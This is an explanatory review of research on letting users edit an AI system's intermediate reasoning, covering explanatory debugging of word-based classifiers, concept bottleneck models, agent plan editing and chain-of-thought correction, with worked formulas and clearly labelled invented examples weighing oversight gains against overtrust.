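# Does letting users edit an AI system's intermediate reasoning improve oversight or breed overtrust?

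## What does it mean to edit a system's intermediate reasoning?

Many AI systems show intermediate reasoning, meaning anything between the input and the output that a person could inspect or change. For example, a mail filter can list the words that counted for and against a message, and a language model can write out its working before it answers. Some systems let the person change this reasoning, and then either work out the answer again or learn from the change. Researchers call such a change an edit or an intervention.

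Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and someone who can edit a system's reasoning might stop a mistake before it becomes a decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks call for it. Editing the reasoning is one way to intervene, but someone who has just corrected a system may check the result less carefully than someone who has not.

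### Four things people can edit

The simplest thing to edit is a feature weight, a number that sets how much one piece of the input, often a single word, counts towards each possible answer. For example, a program that sorts email might give the word "delivery" a large weight towards the online shopping folder, and so put a message from a maternity ward there. A user who can see the weight can lower it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, built a word-based classifier that sorted textbook passages into history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most. They had reversed the weights of three words, including "hardware", so that these pointed towards history. Some participants could change which words the system highlighted.

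A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties with names that a person would recognise, and then computes its answer from them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used one to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. Participants saw six cues beside each message, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". Each cue was blue if the model had detected it and grey if it had not. If a message threatens to close an account by midnight but "time pressure" is grey, the user can click the cue to turn it on, and the model recomputes its verdict.

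Users can edit the plan of an agent, which is a language model with access to tools such as a payment system or a booking service. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), people worked with an agent on everyday errands in a simulated environment. One errand was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 US dollars. The agent's plan put both trades in one step. Because the agent turned each main step into exactly one action, it would make one trade and miss the other. A user who saw the problem could split the step in two.

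The chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Ask a chatbot how much paint a room needs, and the chain may add up four walls and forget to subtract the windows. The user puts in the missing step and asks for the answer again. Designers have tried several ways to allow this:

- In *Co-CoT* (2025), the model asks in conversation whether the user wants to change any step before it gives a final answer.
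- *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) presents the chain as a tree whose parts users can add, edit, delete or regenerate.
- Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, let the user revise the chain like a document with tracked changes. Their software finds what changed, marks the user's wording for emphasis, strips out most of what came after it, and sends the question back to the model with the revised reasoning attached.

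### Changing one answer or changing the model

Clicking "time pressure" affects only one email. It doesn't change the model, which may miss the same cue in a later message. The plan and chain-of-thought edits just described also affect only the current task.

Edits to features often also change how the system handles messages that nobody has looked at yet. Honeycutt and colleagues describe two ways to make such edits, both of which have this effect. The user can change a weight directly, which works well for simple models. Or the user can correct the explanation, for instance by marking the words that should have mattered, and the developers' software then retrains the model until its explanations come closer to the correction.

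Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, and systemic oversight, where someone recalibrates or retrains the system. A mistaken edit that retrains the model can spoil many answers rather than just one, and the editor will never see some of them. Retraining is also harder to check. Someone who clicks on a concept can see at once whether the verdict changes, but someone told that the model is "updating" has to trust that it is. In an experiment on face detection, Honeycutt and colleagues told some participants that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The system never changed, yet when asked whether it correctly used their feedback, those participants still leaned towards yes, with a mean of 4.71 on a seven-point scale.

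### Belief and behaviour

Trust is a person's belief about how reliable a system is. Many authors start from the definition by human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, for whom trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Researchers usually measure this attitude by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the system's output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) points out that an observer can see reliance directly, but not trust.

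*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines overtrust as a belief in a system's trustworthiness that exceeds its actual trustworthiness. For example, a user overtrusts a phishing detector if they believe it is right about 95% of emails when it is right about only 80%. Overreliance is the acceptance of a wrong output, such as the verdict "legitimate" on a fraudulent message. Overtrust and overreliance often occur together, but someone in a hurry may accept a wrong verdict that they half doubt. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) mention saving time and reducing workload as influences on reliance besides trust, and they describe the relationship between trust and reliance as not linear.

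Calibrated trust is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), what matters is whether people's judgements and behaviour track what the system can do under the conditions they meet. An overall rating cannot capture this, so He and colleagues measured trust case by case. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as calibrated if the answer was yes for a top-quality plan or no for any other.

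Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss what it misses, instead of checking for oneself. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) uses the term as a synonym for overreliance, while Ibrahim and colleagues list it among the explanations for overreliance. The second usage is more helpful because it separates the tendency from the resulting errors and lets experiments test how far one causes the other.

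Illusory control is the feeling that one's actions shape an outcome more than they do. The participants who believed that the face detector was using their corrections had this feeling. Organisations can also put people in a similar position. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

### Why a questionnaire cannot show better oversight

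Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Scores for trust or the feeling of control don't measure the likelihood or severity of harm. Higher trust is good if the system deserves it and bad otherwise, and a trust score doesn't show which is the case.

Users' ratings of a system can also change when its performance does not. In two text-classification experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, participants thought the system was more accurate in the last round than in the first, although its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. This happened whether or not they could give feedback. Conversely, in the study of agents by He and colleagues, letting people edit plans made no significant difference to trust on the questionnaire, but it improved the average quality of one flawed plan and lowered that of three plans that had been good from the start.

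Another measure is how often people follow the system, but it has a similar problem. Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. One user accepts exactly the 80 right answers, while another accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Both accept 80 answers, but only the first user has done any useful checking. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the general point that agreement with an AI system reveals little unless the researcher also records whether the advice was correct.

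The name of a measure is also a poor guide to what it measures. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, even though the concepts differ.

### The chain an edit must pass through

Better oversight would mean that people accept fewer wrong outputs. For an edit to bring that about, five things have to happen in order:

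1. The step is wrong.
2. The person notices.
3. The edit is right.
4. The output follows the edit.
5. The person still judges the new output soundly.

In the currency errand, the plan has a fault, so the first condition holds. The user must then notice that one step contains two trades. The right edit is to split the step, since deleting half of it would permanently remove one trade. The agent must then carry out both trades as the new plan describes. The user must still check the amounts, because the agent can make mistakes when carrying out a good plan.

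According to Gaube and colleagues, noticing requires that the relevant information be available to overseers and that they detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, overseers also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take.

The fourth condition depends on causal faithfulness, the degree to which the answer depends on the stated reasoning. Concept bottleneck models have an advantage because they compute their answer from the concepts, though one corrected cue may not outweigh the other five. A language model's answer doesn't have to follow from its stated reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that a model could repeat its earlier wrong continuation after a correction because the revised text was so close to the original.

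### Putting numbers on the chain

For a task that turns on one step, so that the output is wrong exactly when the step is wrong, the first four conditions fit into a short formula:

net gain in correct outputs = e·h·g·p − (1 − e)·f·b·q

The first product is the share of tasks in which an edit corrects a wrong output, and the second is the share in which an edit makes a right output wrong. All the values in this table are invented.

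| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| e | share of steps that are wrong | 0.20 |
| h | chance that the person edits a wrong step | 0.40 |
| g | chance that this edit repairs the step | 0.9 |
| p | chance that the output follows the repair | 0.6 |
| f | chance that the person edits a right step | 0.05 |
| b | chance that this edit spoils the step | 0.5 |
| q | chance that the output follows the damage | 0.8 |

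In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, the step is wrong in 200. The person edits 80 of those steps and repairs 72, and the output follows the repair in about 43 cases. In the other 800 tasks the step is right, but the person edits 40 of them anyway and spoils 20, and the output goes wrong in 16. The net gain is about 27 correct outputs, and the share of wrong outputs falls from 20% to about 17.3%.

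That is a small return for a person who is eight times as likely to edit a wrong step as a right one. Much of the loss comes from missed errors and from outputs that ignore the repair. The balance also depends heavily on how good the system was to begin with. Editing helps only if

h / f > [(1 − e) / e] × [b·q / (g·p)]

With the invented values, the right-hand side is about 3, so a ratio of 8 is well above it. If the same person edits the reasoning of a better system, one with only 5% of its steps wrong, the right-hand side rises to about 14, and the edits increase wrong outputs from 5% to about 5.8%.

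Psychologists have long used h and f for the hit rate and false-alarm rate of signal detection theory. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies that theory to people who check AI-assisted work, where a hit means correcting an error and a false alarm means changing a true statement. A checker's sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. The paper's formula for the best threshold contains the same odds of right to wrong as the condition above, so a checker should require stronger evidence before changing anything when errors are rarer.

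Real editors can be less discerning than the one in the invented example. Bogani and colleagues found that people changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts in emails and 9% of the correctly detected ones. In a second task, with pictures of sparrows, they changed 33% and 5%. Sensitivity was about 0.6 for the emails and 1.2 for the birds, compared with 1.4 in the invented example. If we use these rates for h and f in the formula and keep everything else the same, editing lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point on the emails and raises it by about two points on the birds. These estimates are rough because the tasks involved six concepts rather than one step.

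*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for both halves of the formula from a real model. On a standard set of bird photographs, the model was right 76.46% of the time. The researchers then strengthened every concept labelled as present in each picture. This corrected 60.67% of the errors and made 9.92% of the right answers wrong, so accuracy rose to 83.16%, as the formula gives. When they shuffled the labels, so that each picture received the same number of edits but in the wrong places, accuracy fell to 53.54%. An object detector, not a person, supplied the labels that determined the edits. In the training data, it searched each picture only for concepts that belonged to the correct species. If the test labels were made the same way, they contained a hint about the correct species that a human editor would not have.

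### When acceptance rises

The formula leaves out the fifth condition, sound judgement of the new output, and poor judgement can undo the gain from editing. In the invented example, if people accepted 60% of the 200 wrong outputs in 1,000 tasks before anyone could edit, they accepted 120 errors, or 12% of tasks. Editing cuts the wrong outputs to about 173. But if people who have edited accept 75% of those, accepted errors rise to about 130, or 13% of tasks, so oversight is worse even though the system is more accurate.

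Editing reduces accepted errors as long as people accept less than about 69% of wrong outputs (120 divided by 173). This break-even rate depends on how faithfully the system follows edits. If the output always followed the edit, whether the edit was right or wrong, p and q would both be 1 and wrong outputs would fall to 148 in 1,000. The break-even rate would then be 81%, and the rise in acceptance from 60% to 75% would leave 111 accepted errors, fewer than the original 120.

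## Do people's corrections to explanations improve a model?

Most software that learns from its users accepts only new labels as corrections. Someone who finds a work message in the junk folder can move it out, but can't tell the filter that it gave too much weight to the word "free". Since the 2000s, researchers have been trying to let people correct a model's reasons as well. These corrections can improve a model, mostly when it has seen few examples, but they can also make a good model worse.

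### How the research began

Margaret Burnett and others at Oregon State University had built tools for end-user debugging, which helped ordinary spreadsheet users find faulty formulas. In the 2000s the group turned to programs that learn. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) explained why users would have to repair such programs themselves. A mail filter trained on one person's mail differs from everyone else's, so the specialist who wrote the learning algorithm can't fix each copy, and only that person can judge whether it sorts the mail correctly.

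Researchers first studied what users would say if they could say anything. In 2007, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, gave 13 students printed emails from the energy company Enron. Two learning algorithms had sorted the emails into four folders, and each printout explained the choice with a rule, a list of keywords or a similar earlier message. The students could write whatever they liked on the paper.

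Participants made 331 suggestions. About half (53%) were to use different words, and another 12% were to change how much a word counted. Other suggestions were harder to use. One student wanted a message to go under company news because it came from the chairman, but the program had no way to identify the chairman. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could use roughly half of the suggestions.

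The students also made mistakes. They disagreed with the predicted folder for 28% of the messages, and the program had been right in about a fifth of those cases. How much they helped seems to have depended on the algorithm. On the full set of emails, one algorithm was right 60% of the time and the other 75%. After the students corrected the folders, accuracy was 71–72% whichever explanation they had seen. The comparison is rough because each student handled only some of the emails, but it is consistent with fallible correctors helping less when a system makes fewer errors.

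### How editing a word changes a prediction

The Oregon State group called its method explanatory debugging. The system explains a prediction, the user corrects the explanation, and the system uses the correction in its later predictions. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built this into EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email reader and sorts messages into two folders. They chose a simple algorithm, multinomial naive Bayes, because they could show users nearly everything it does. It works in four steps:

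1. For each folder, the program estimates the probability of each word it knows. This is the number of times the word occurs in that folder, divided by the total for all known words there.
2. It multiplies together the probabilities of the words in the new message.
3. It multiplies the result by the folder's share of all sorted messages.
4. The folder with the larger product wins.

The program also adds a small number, normally 1, to every count. Otherwise a single word that had never appeared in a folder would reduce the whole product to zero. For word n and folder c, the estimate is

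Pr(word n | folder c) = (p_nc + F_nc) / Σ_x (p_xc + F_xc)

where F is the real count, p is the added number, and the sum runs over all the words the program knows. A user who drags a word's bar upwards for one folder raises p, as if the word had occurred there more often than it really did. A user who removes a word takes it out of the calculation altogether.

Here is an invented example. A program knows ten words, and its hockey and baseball folders hold equally many messages. Each folder contains 40 occurrences of the ten words, so after the program adds 1 for each word, the total is 50. Two of the words look like this:

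| Word | Count in hockey | Count in baseball | Probability in hockey | Probability in baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 7 | 1 | 8/50 = 0.16 | 2/50 = 0.04 |
| Toronto | 1 | 9 | 2/50 = 0.04 | 10/50 = 0.20 |

A message about Toronto's hockey team contains each of these words once and none of the other eight. The product is 0.16 × 0.04 = 0.0064 for hockey and 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.0080 for baseball. Baseball's share of the total is 0.0080 / 0.0144, or 56%, so the message goes to the wrong folder.

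The user could make "ice" count for more in hockey. Adding ten imaginary occurrences raises its probability there to 18/60 = 0.30. This also increases the hockey folder's total from 50 to 60, so the probability of "Toronto" there drops slightly, to 2/60. The hockey product is now 0.0100, and the model predicts hockey with 56% probability. The user could instead remove "Toronto". Then "ice" has a probability of 8/48 in hockey and 2/40 in baseball, and the model predicts hockey with 77% probability.

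Removing "Toronto" does worse than changing "ice" on a message about Toronto's baseball team whose only known word is "Toronto", even though removal otherwise looks like the better repair. The original program would have given baseball 83%, and after the change to "ice" it gives 86%. After the removal of "Toronto", it has no known words to use and stays at 50%.

EluciDebug is designed to make such side effects visible. It shows the words in a message that are in the program's vocabulary as a cloud, with larger type for words that better separate the folders. Below the cloud, bars show how many messages each folder holds. Another panel lists the whole vocabulary, with bars the user can drag. After each edit, the program recalculates all its predictions, shades the messages that have changed folder, and marks rises and falls in confidence with arrows. The user can undo any change.

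Kulesza and colleagues also had to keep users' edits from losing influence as data accumulated. Adding ten imaginary occurrences to seven real ones has a large effect, but adding them to 700 has very little. The program therefore rescales p as new messages come in, so that the user's edits keep the same weight relative to the data.

### Testing the method

In the 2015 experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. The program started with five hockey and five baseball messages, and another 1,185 were unsorted. Forty participants used the full EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, so they could only put messages in folders.

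Kulesza and colleagues measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of messages assigned to a class that belong there with the share of messages belonging to that class that the program finds. They tested understanding afterwards by asking participants to predict where a program would put 12 short messages and to give reasons. Only the reasons earned points, up to 24.

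| Average per participant | Full EluciDebug | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Final F1, words in use during the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1, all words as features | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gain in F1 per action, all words as features | 0.97% | 0.65% |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The two final F1 scores favour different groups because they use different numbers of words. During the session, the labelling group's program used only the ten words that best separated the folders. People with the full version added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2, so they had about 36. When the researchers later recalculated the scores using all the words in the labelled messages, the labelling group scored higher because it had supplied almost four times as many examples. However, labelling never scored higher for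 the same number of actions.

Editing words is therefore a good way to start training a model, or to teach it something when very few examples exist. Labelling works better when examples are plentiful and quick to label. The editing tools may have distracted people from labelling. Three participants with the full version labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

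Understanding was 52% higher with the full version. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to the topic, on which the editing group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the labelling group 2.8. However, the editing group had some help during the test, because they could look at a word panel like the one in the program. Few people in either group realised that the size of a folder matters. Those who understood the program better tended to end up with a better classifier, but the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be perfect.

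### Where users got stuck

Two earlier prototypes had been less successful. One of them, AutoCoder, which Kulesza and colleagues tested in 2010, labelled segments of transcripts for social scientists with tags such as "seeking information". In a preliminary study, the researchers had asked nine students how they thought such a program worked. Before seeing any explanations, none of the students thought that the absence of a word could affect the label, though it often does. For example, a segment without a question mark is less likely to be a request for information.

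In the main study, 74 people each used two of four versions of AutoCoder. All the versions gave reasons for their predictions and let users add reasons of their own. They differed in what else they showed:

- One version had nothing more.
- One added details of the program's logic, including which absent words had counted and how many segments each reason affected.
- One added information about the program's output: a pie chart of its confidence in each label, and a bar comparing how often the user and the program had used each label.
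- One had all of these.

The researchers compared classifiers that used the participants' reasons with classifiers that used only their label changes. The reasons significantly improved accuracy only in the version with output information and no extra logic. The average gain was 18%, but individual results ranged from a loss of 33% to a gain of 204%. In the other three versions, many of the changes reduced accuracy, and accuracy didn't change significantly overall. One participant called the explanations about absent words "very confusing".

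The pie chart had a drawback too. One participant said it helped them decide when they were unsure, and another felt obliged to agree with the program. They were supposed to be teaching the program, so if they took their answers from it, they were passing its mistakes back to it as corrections.

A year later, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, looked more closely at what goes wrong. They recorded 11 pairs of students talking to each other while they corrected an email sorter. A pair could ask why a message was going to a certain folder, and the program would show a row of sliders, one for each word. Suppose the program was about to put a message about computer systems in the résumé folder. The sliders might show that it gave "please" equal importance for the résumé and systems folders. If the users rarely saw "please"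 in messages from the systems group, they could lower the word's slider for the systems folder and watch the predictions change.

In 40 minutes, the average pair filed 16 messages and ran into 29 difficulties. In 40% of these, they couldn't decide which word to change. Another 28% were about how their changes had combined to produce the current predictions. For example, one participant marked "resume" as required and then asked why the message hadn't moved. Only 12% were about which way to move a slider or how far. The difficulties didn't become rarer with practice. The students most often asked for specific advice on which word to change and by how much.

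Users had plenty of errors to work on, but they struggled to find the cause of each one because the program used about 6,000 words and any of them might be the cause. This is partly why EluciDebug starts with only ten words. For the 2011 prototype, the researchers had also rejected an earlier method that combined the user's weight for a word with the program's own, because users felt that it didn't follow their instructions.

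### Retraining on a corrected explanation

Users usually can't change how a neural network treats a word or a patch of an image by editing a single number, so the correction has to be made through training. Researchers have found two main ways to do this.

One is to turn the correction into new examples. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, developed a method called CAIPI. The program picks an example from which it is likely to learn a lot, makes a prediction and shows which parts of the example mattered most. To find those parts it uses LIME, a tool that imitates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one example with a much simpler one. What happens next depends on the prediction:

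- If the answer and the explanation are both right, the user does nothing.
- If the answer is wrong, the user gives the right one.
- If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that shouldn't have counted.

In the last case, CAIPI makes several copies of the example, changes only the marked part, and keeps the label. For example, if a program correctly files a message under hockey but relies on the word "Toronto", the copies could leave out "Toronto" and keep the hockey label. A model trained on them learns that the answer stays the same without the word. *LIMEADE* (2020) describes a similar method, which generates artificial examples typical of the features the user commented on and then retrains the model.

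The other way is to change what the model is penalised for during training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Training adjusts a model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and theirs has three parts:

loss = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to that class. The last part keeps the model's parameters θ small, which is also common practice.

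The middle part contains the correction. A_nd is 1 if someone has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities would shift if that feature changed slightly. The penalty is large when the model's predictions are highly sensitive to a marked feature, and λ₁ sets how much the penalty counts compared with getting the labels right.

In a simple two-class model (a logistic regression) where a marked feature has a weight of 2 and the predicted probability is 0.9, the derivative is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −1.6, and the penalty is its square, 2.56. If the model can reach the same prediction with a weight of 1 on that feature, by relying more on other features, the penalty falls to 0.64. Training therefore moves the model away from the marked feature wherever other features can produce the same prediction.

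Teso and Kersting compared the two methods on small pictures of clothes. They had added a grey patch to a corner of every picture. The shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections relied on the patch and got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised accuracy to 82%, and adding more copies raised it slightly above the 85% reached with Ross and colleagues' penalty.

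A program made all of these corrections, marking exactly the right pixels in every training picture, which would be too tedious for a person. People took part only in a separate questionnaire, in which 17 students watched three recordings of a system learning to classify tiny images. The system made the same predictions each time, and the students corrected nothing. When they saw no explanations, 6 of the 17 believed that the system had learned the right rule. This rose to 11 when the explanations ended up showing the right rule, and fell to 2 when they kept showing a wrong one. So people can use explanations to notice that a model is right for the wrong reasons, but the questionnaire didn't test how well they would mark the parts responsible.

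Even perfect corrections don't always work. In another simulation, Teso and Kersting used coloured grids that fitted two different rules at once, so the labels alone could not identify the intended rule. Corrections pushed one type of classifier firmly towards that rule but had little effect on a second type, which tends to spread its weight over many features and was poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few.

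Raghavan, Madani and Jones, in *InterActive Feature Selection*, also found that advice about words could greatly improve text classifiers, but the advice had to come from an "oracle" that knew which words were most predictive, and real users don't have such perfect knowledge.

### When sensible edits don't help

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested real people's edits more strictly. They asked 25 people who had studied or practised machine learning to improve a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Each participant saw 56 words, one at a time, and decided whether the classifier should use each one. Participants also saw examples of each word in use and the classifier's scores with and without it.

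The scores participants saw came from a set of 100 reviews, on which the average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 as they worked. But the classifier got no better at judging new reviews. On 2,500 other reviews that the researchers had held back for testing, the average F1 went from 0.774 to 0.763, which is not a significant change.

This is overfitting, because the edits suited peculiarities of the reviews on the screen. A gain of 0.04 on a set of 100 reviews is only about four more classified correctly, and someone making 56 decisions could easily gain four by chance.

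Participants removed 28 of the 56 words on average, but only about half of those removals agreed with the score. A statistical model of their choices suggested that a word's emotional force counted about three times as much as the score. Emotional force is a reasonable guide to a single word, since "awful" is more informative about a film than "life" is. But the classifier combined more than 6,000 words and phrases, and a word that looks neutral may still carry information alongside others.

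Wu and colleagues then simulated editing in 97,200 runs with different data, algorithms and strategies. One strategy was to take the worst misclassified document and change features until the classifier got it right. They had expected this to do the most damage, but it was no worse than the others, and on average none of the strategies had a significant effect. The amount of data made more difference, with edits helping slightly in samples of 500 documents and hurting slightly in samples of 5,000. Edits could also improve a badly set up model, but it was still a poor one.

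This is more consistent with the EluciDebug results than it first appears. EluciDebug started with ten labelled messages, so users had a great deal of knowledge that the program lacked. They could also add new words, adjust weights and label messages. In the film-review study, the classifier was trained on 400 reviews, and participants could only keep or drop words it had selected as informative.

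### When users edit a profile of themselves

People might make better corrections when the subject is their own interests. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested this with YourNews, a website that recommends articles. The site builds a profile of keywords from what a person has read and looks for new articles with similar words. In one version, users could see their profile, remove keywords and add others, and the recommendations changed immediately.

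Ten graduate students acted as analysts collecting news on school security and contaminated food. Each used the editable version for one topic and the ordinary version for the other. The ordinary version recommended more relevant articles. With it, 87% of the items students selected for their reports were relevant, compared with 75% when they could edit the profile, and their reports covered more of the main events.

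Removing keywords seemed to do about four times as much harm as adding them. One student removed 15, and only 30% of that student's top 20 recommendations were relevant, compared with 94% and 100% for two students on the same topic who left their profiles alone. With five people per topic, one person can create this pattern, and someone who is already getting bad recommendations has more reason to edit. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence, though it is also small.

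A keyword gets into the profile because it appeared in articles the person chose to read. Removing a keyword may be worse than adding one because it discards all of that evidence, as removing "Toronto" did in the hockey example, whereas an extra keyword only dilutes the evidence.

Ahn and colleagues knew of one earlier experiment with editable news profiles, in which users had to wait to see the effects of their changes and tended to improve bad profiles and damage good ones. They had hoped that immediate results would let people learn from their mistakes. Immediate results didn't solve the problem in YourNews, perhaps because readers can see which articles are on the list but not which relevant ones have dropped off it. The students' ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly, so they did not reveal that the editable one was serving the students worse.

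### Finding faults in image classifiers

The users in these experiments were mostly amateurs, or had to judge one word at a time. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine-learning practitioners far more freedom to examine an image classifier. Through an interface, the practitioners could see which pixels had influenced a single prediction, look for features the model relied on across many images, compare classes, and ask what the model would do if something were missing from the picture.

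The researchers give the example of a bird-identification model that might recognise a Gila woodpecker by the cactus it is sitting on. A single heat map that highlights the cactus could be an accident. But if the summary shows that the model used the cactus in most of its woodpecker pictures, the practitioner has probably found a real fault, and can predict that the model will fail on a woodpecker in a tree.

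Two-thirds of the practitioners identified bugs. They used several kinds of explanation, including pictures and text, and followed no standard sequence of steps. But some people misread the explanations and reported the wrong bugs, because they saw what they already expected to see. If they had then retrained the model, they would have been correcting a fault it didn't have.

Balayn and colleagues left repairs to future research, so their results concern only whether people notice that something is wrong. Some other studies of feedback on explanations leave out repairs because they examine what users think of the model. *No Explainability without Accountability*, by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, compared people's perceptions of models with and without the chance to give feedback. The text experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues also examined users' perceptions, using a classifier whose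 accuracy was fixed. This separates the effect of giving feedback from the effect of a better model, but it can't show whether the feedback would have improved the model.

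## Do people correct the right concepts, and does it help?

People have much less to check for errors in a concept bottleneck model than in a classifier that uses thousands of words. In simulations, correcting the concepts makes these models considerably more accurate. Experiments with people have found smaller gains, and only on some tasks.

### How a correction reaches the answer

The model has two parts. An encoder, g, takes an input x, such as an email or a photograph, and estimates the concepts, so c = g(x). A predictor, f, then computes the answer from the concepts, so y = f(c). A user can replace any value in c before f runs.

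This works because f computes the answer from the concepts alone. Some models predict concepts alongside the answer instead of using them to produce it, so changing a concept doesn't change the answer. Others let f use the input as well as the concepts, so what f infers from the input can offset a corrected concept.

In the email model that Bogani and colleagues built, each concept has a value from −1 (absent) to 1 (present). The predictor multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. A concept's box is blue if its value is above zero. Clicking a grey box sets the value to 1, and clicking a blue box sets it to −1.

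In an invented version with three concepts, a positive total means fraud. The email says an account will close at midnight, but the model did not detect the time pressure.

| Concept | Weight | Model's value | Contribution | Contribution after the click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Problem alert | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Operational tone | −1.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
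| Total | | | −1.3 | 0.5 |

The probability of fraud is 1/(1 + e^(−total)), so the click raises it from 21% to 62% and the verdict changes. If the model had detected the operational tone more strongly, with a value of 0.95, the boxes would have the same colours, but the same click would leave the probability at 49% and the verdict at "legitimate". So a user can make the right correction and see no change in the verdict, without being able to tell why.

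### Simulated corrections

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and argued for correcting the models' concepts. One task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

In these experiments, an "oracle", a program with access to the dataset's labels, made the corrections instead of a person. It replaced the model's estimate of a concept with the true value. On the X-rays, replacing just two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Accuracy on the birds also rose substantially, but only after the program corrected several groups of related concepts.

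Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic, because real experts make mistakes. The labels also gave the oracle an advantage. The researchers had assigned every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote, so if most crows had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them. Each "true" value therefore partly revealed the species. For the X-rays, they thought a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but said showing this would require more careful human studies.

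They also found that the benefit of true concepts depends on how the model was trained. Developers can train f separately, on true concepts, or train both parts together by minimising

loss = Σ_i [ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_ij) ]

where L_Y penalises wrong answers, L_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. On the birds, joint training produced fewer errors before any correction (19.9%, compared with 24.0% for separate training), but the separately trained model responded better to corrections. When λ was very small in the X-ray model, putting in the true concepts made its grades slightly worse. Its concept values no longer matched their names well, so f had learned to interpret them differently from a radiologist.

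Many later papers also simulate the person:

- *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, which concerns skin lesions, represents a clinician's corrections by replacing every predicted concept with its true value.
- *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates corrections only on pictures that the model has misclassified, whereas a real user doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong.
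- Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, use the term "human interventions" for a test in which software adds a concept from the correct class to a description of the picture.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives a general formula for the benefit. With f as the predictor, it is

gain in accuracy = P[f(t(g(x), x)) = y] − P[f(g(x)) = y]

where t is whatever process corrects the concepts. In a simulation, t copies the true labels. A real person is a different t, who overlooks some wrong concepts and changes some right ones, so a simulated gain shows what the model could do with an ideal user.

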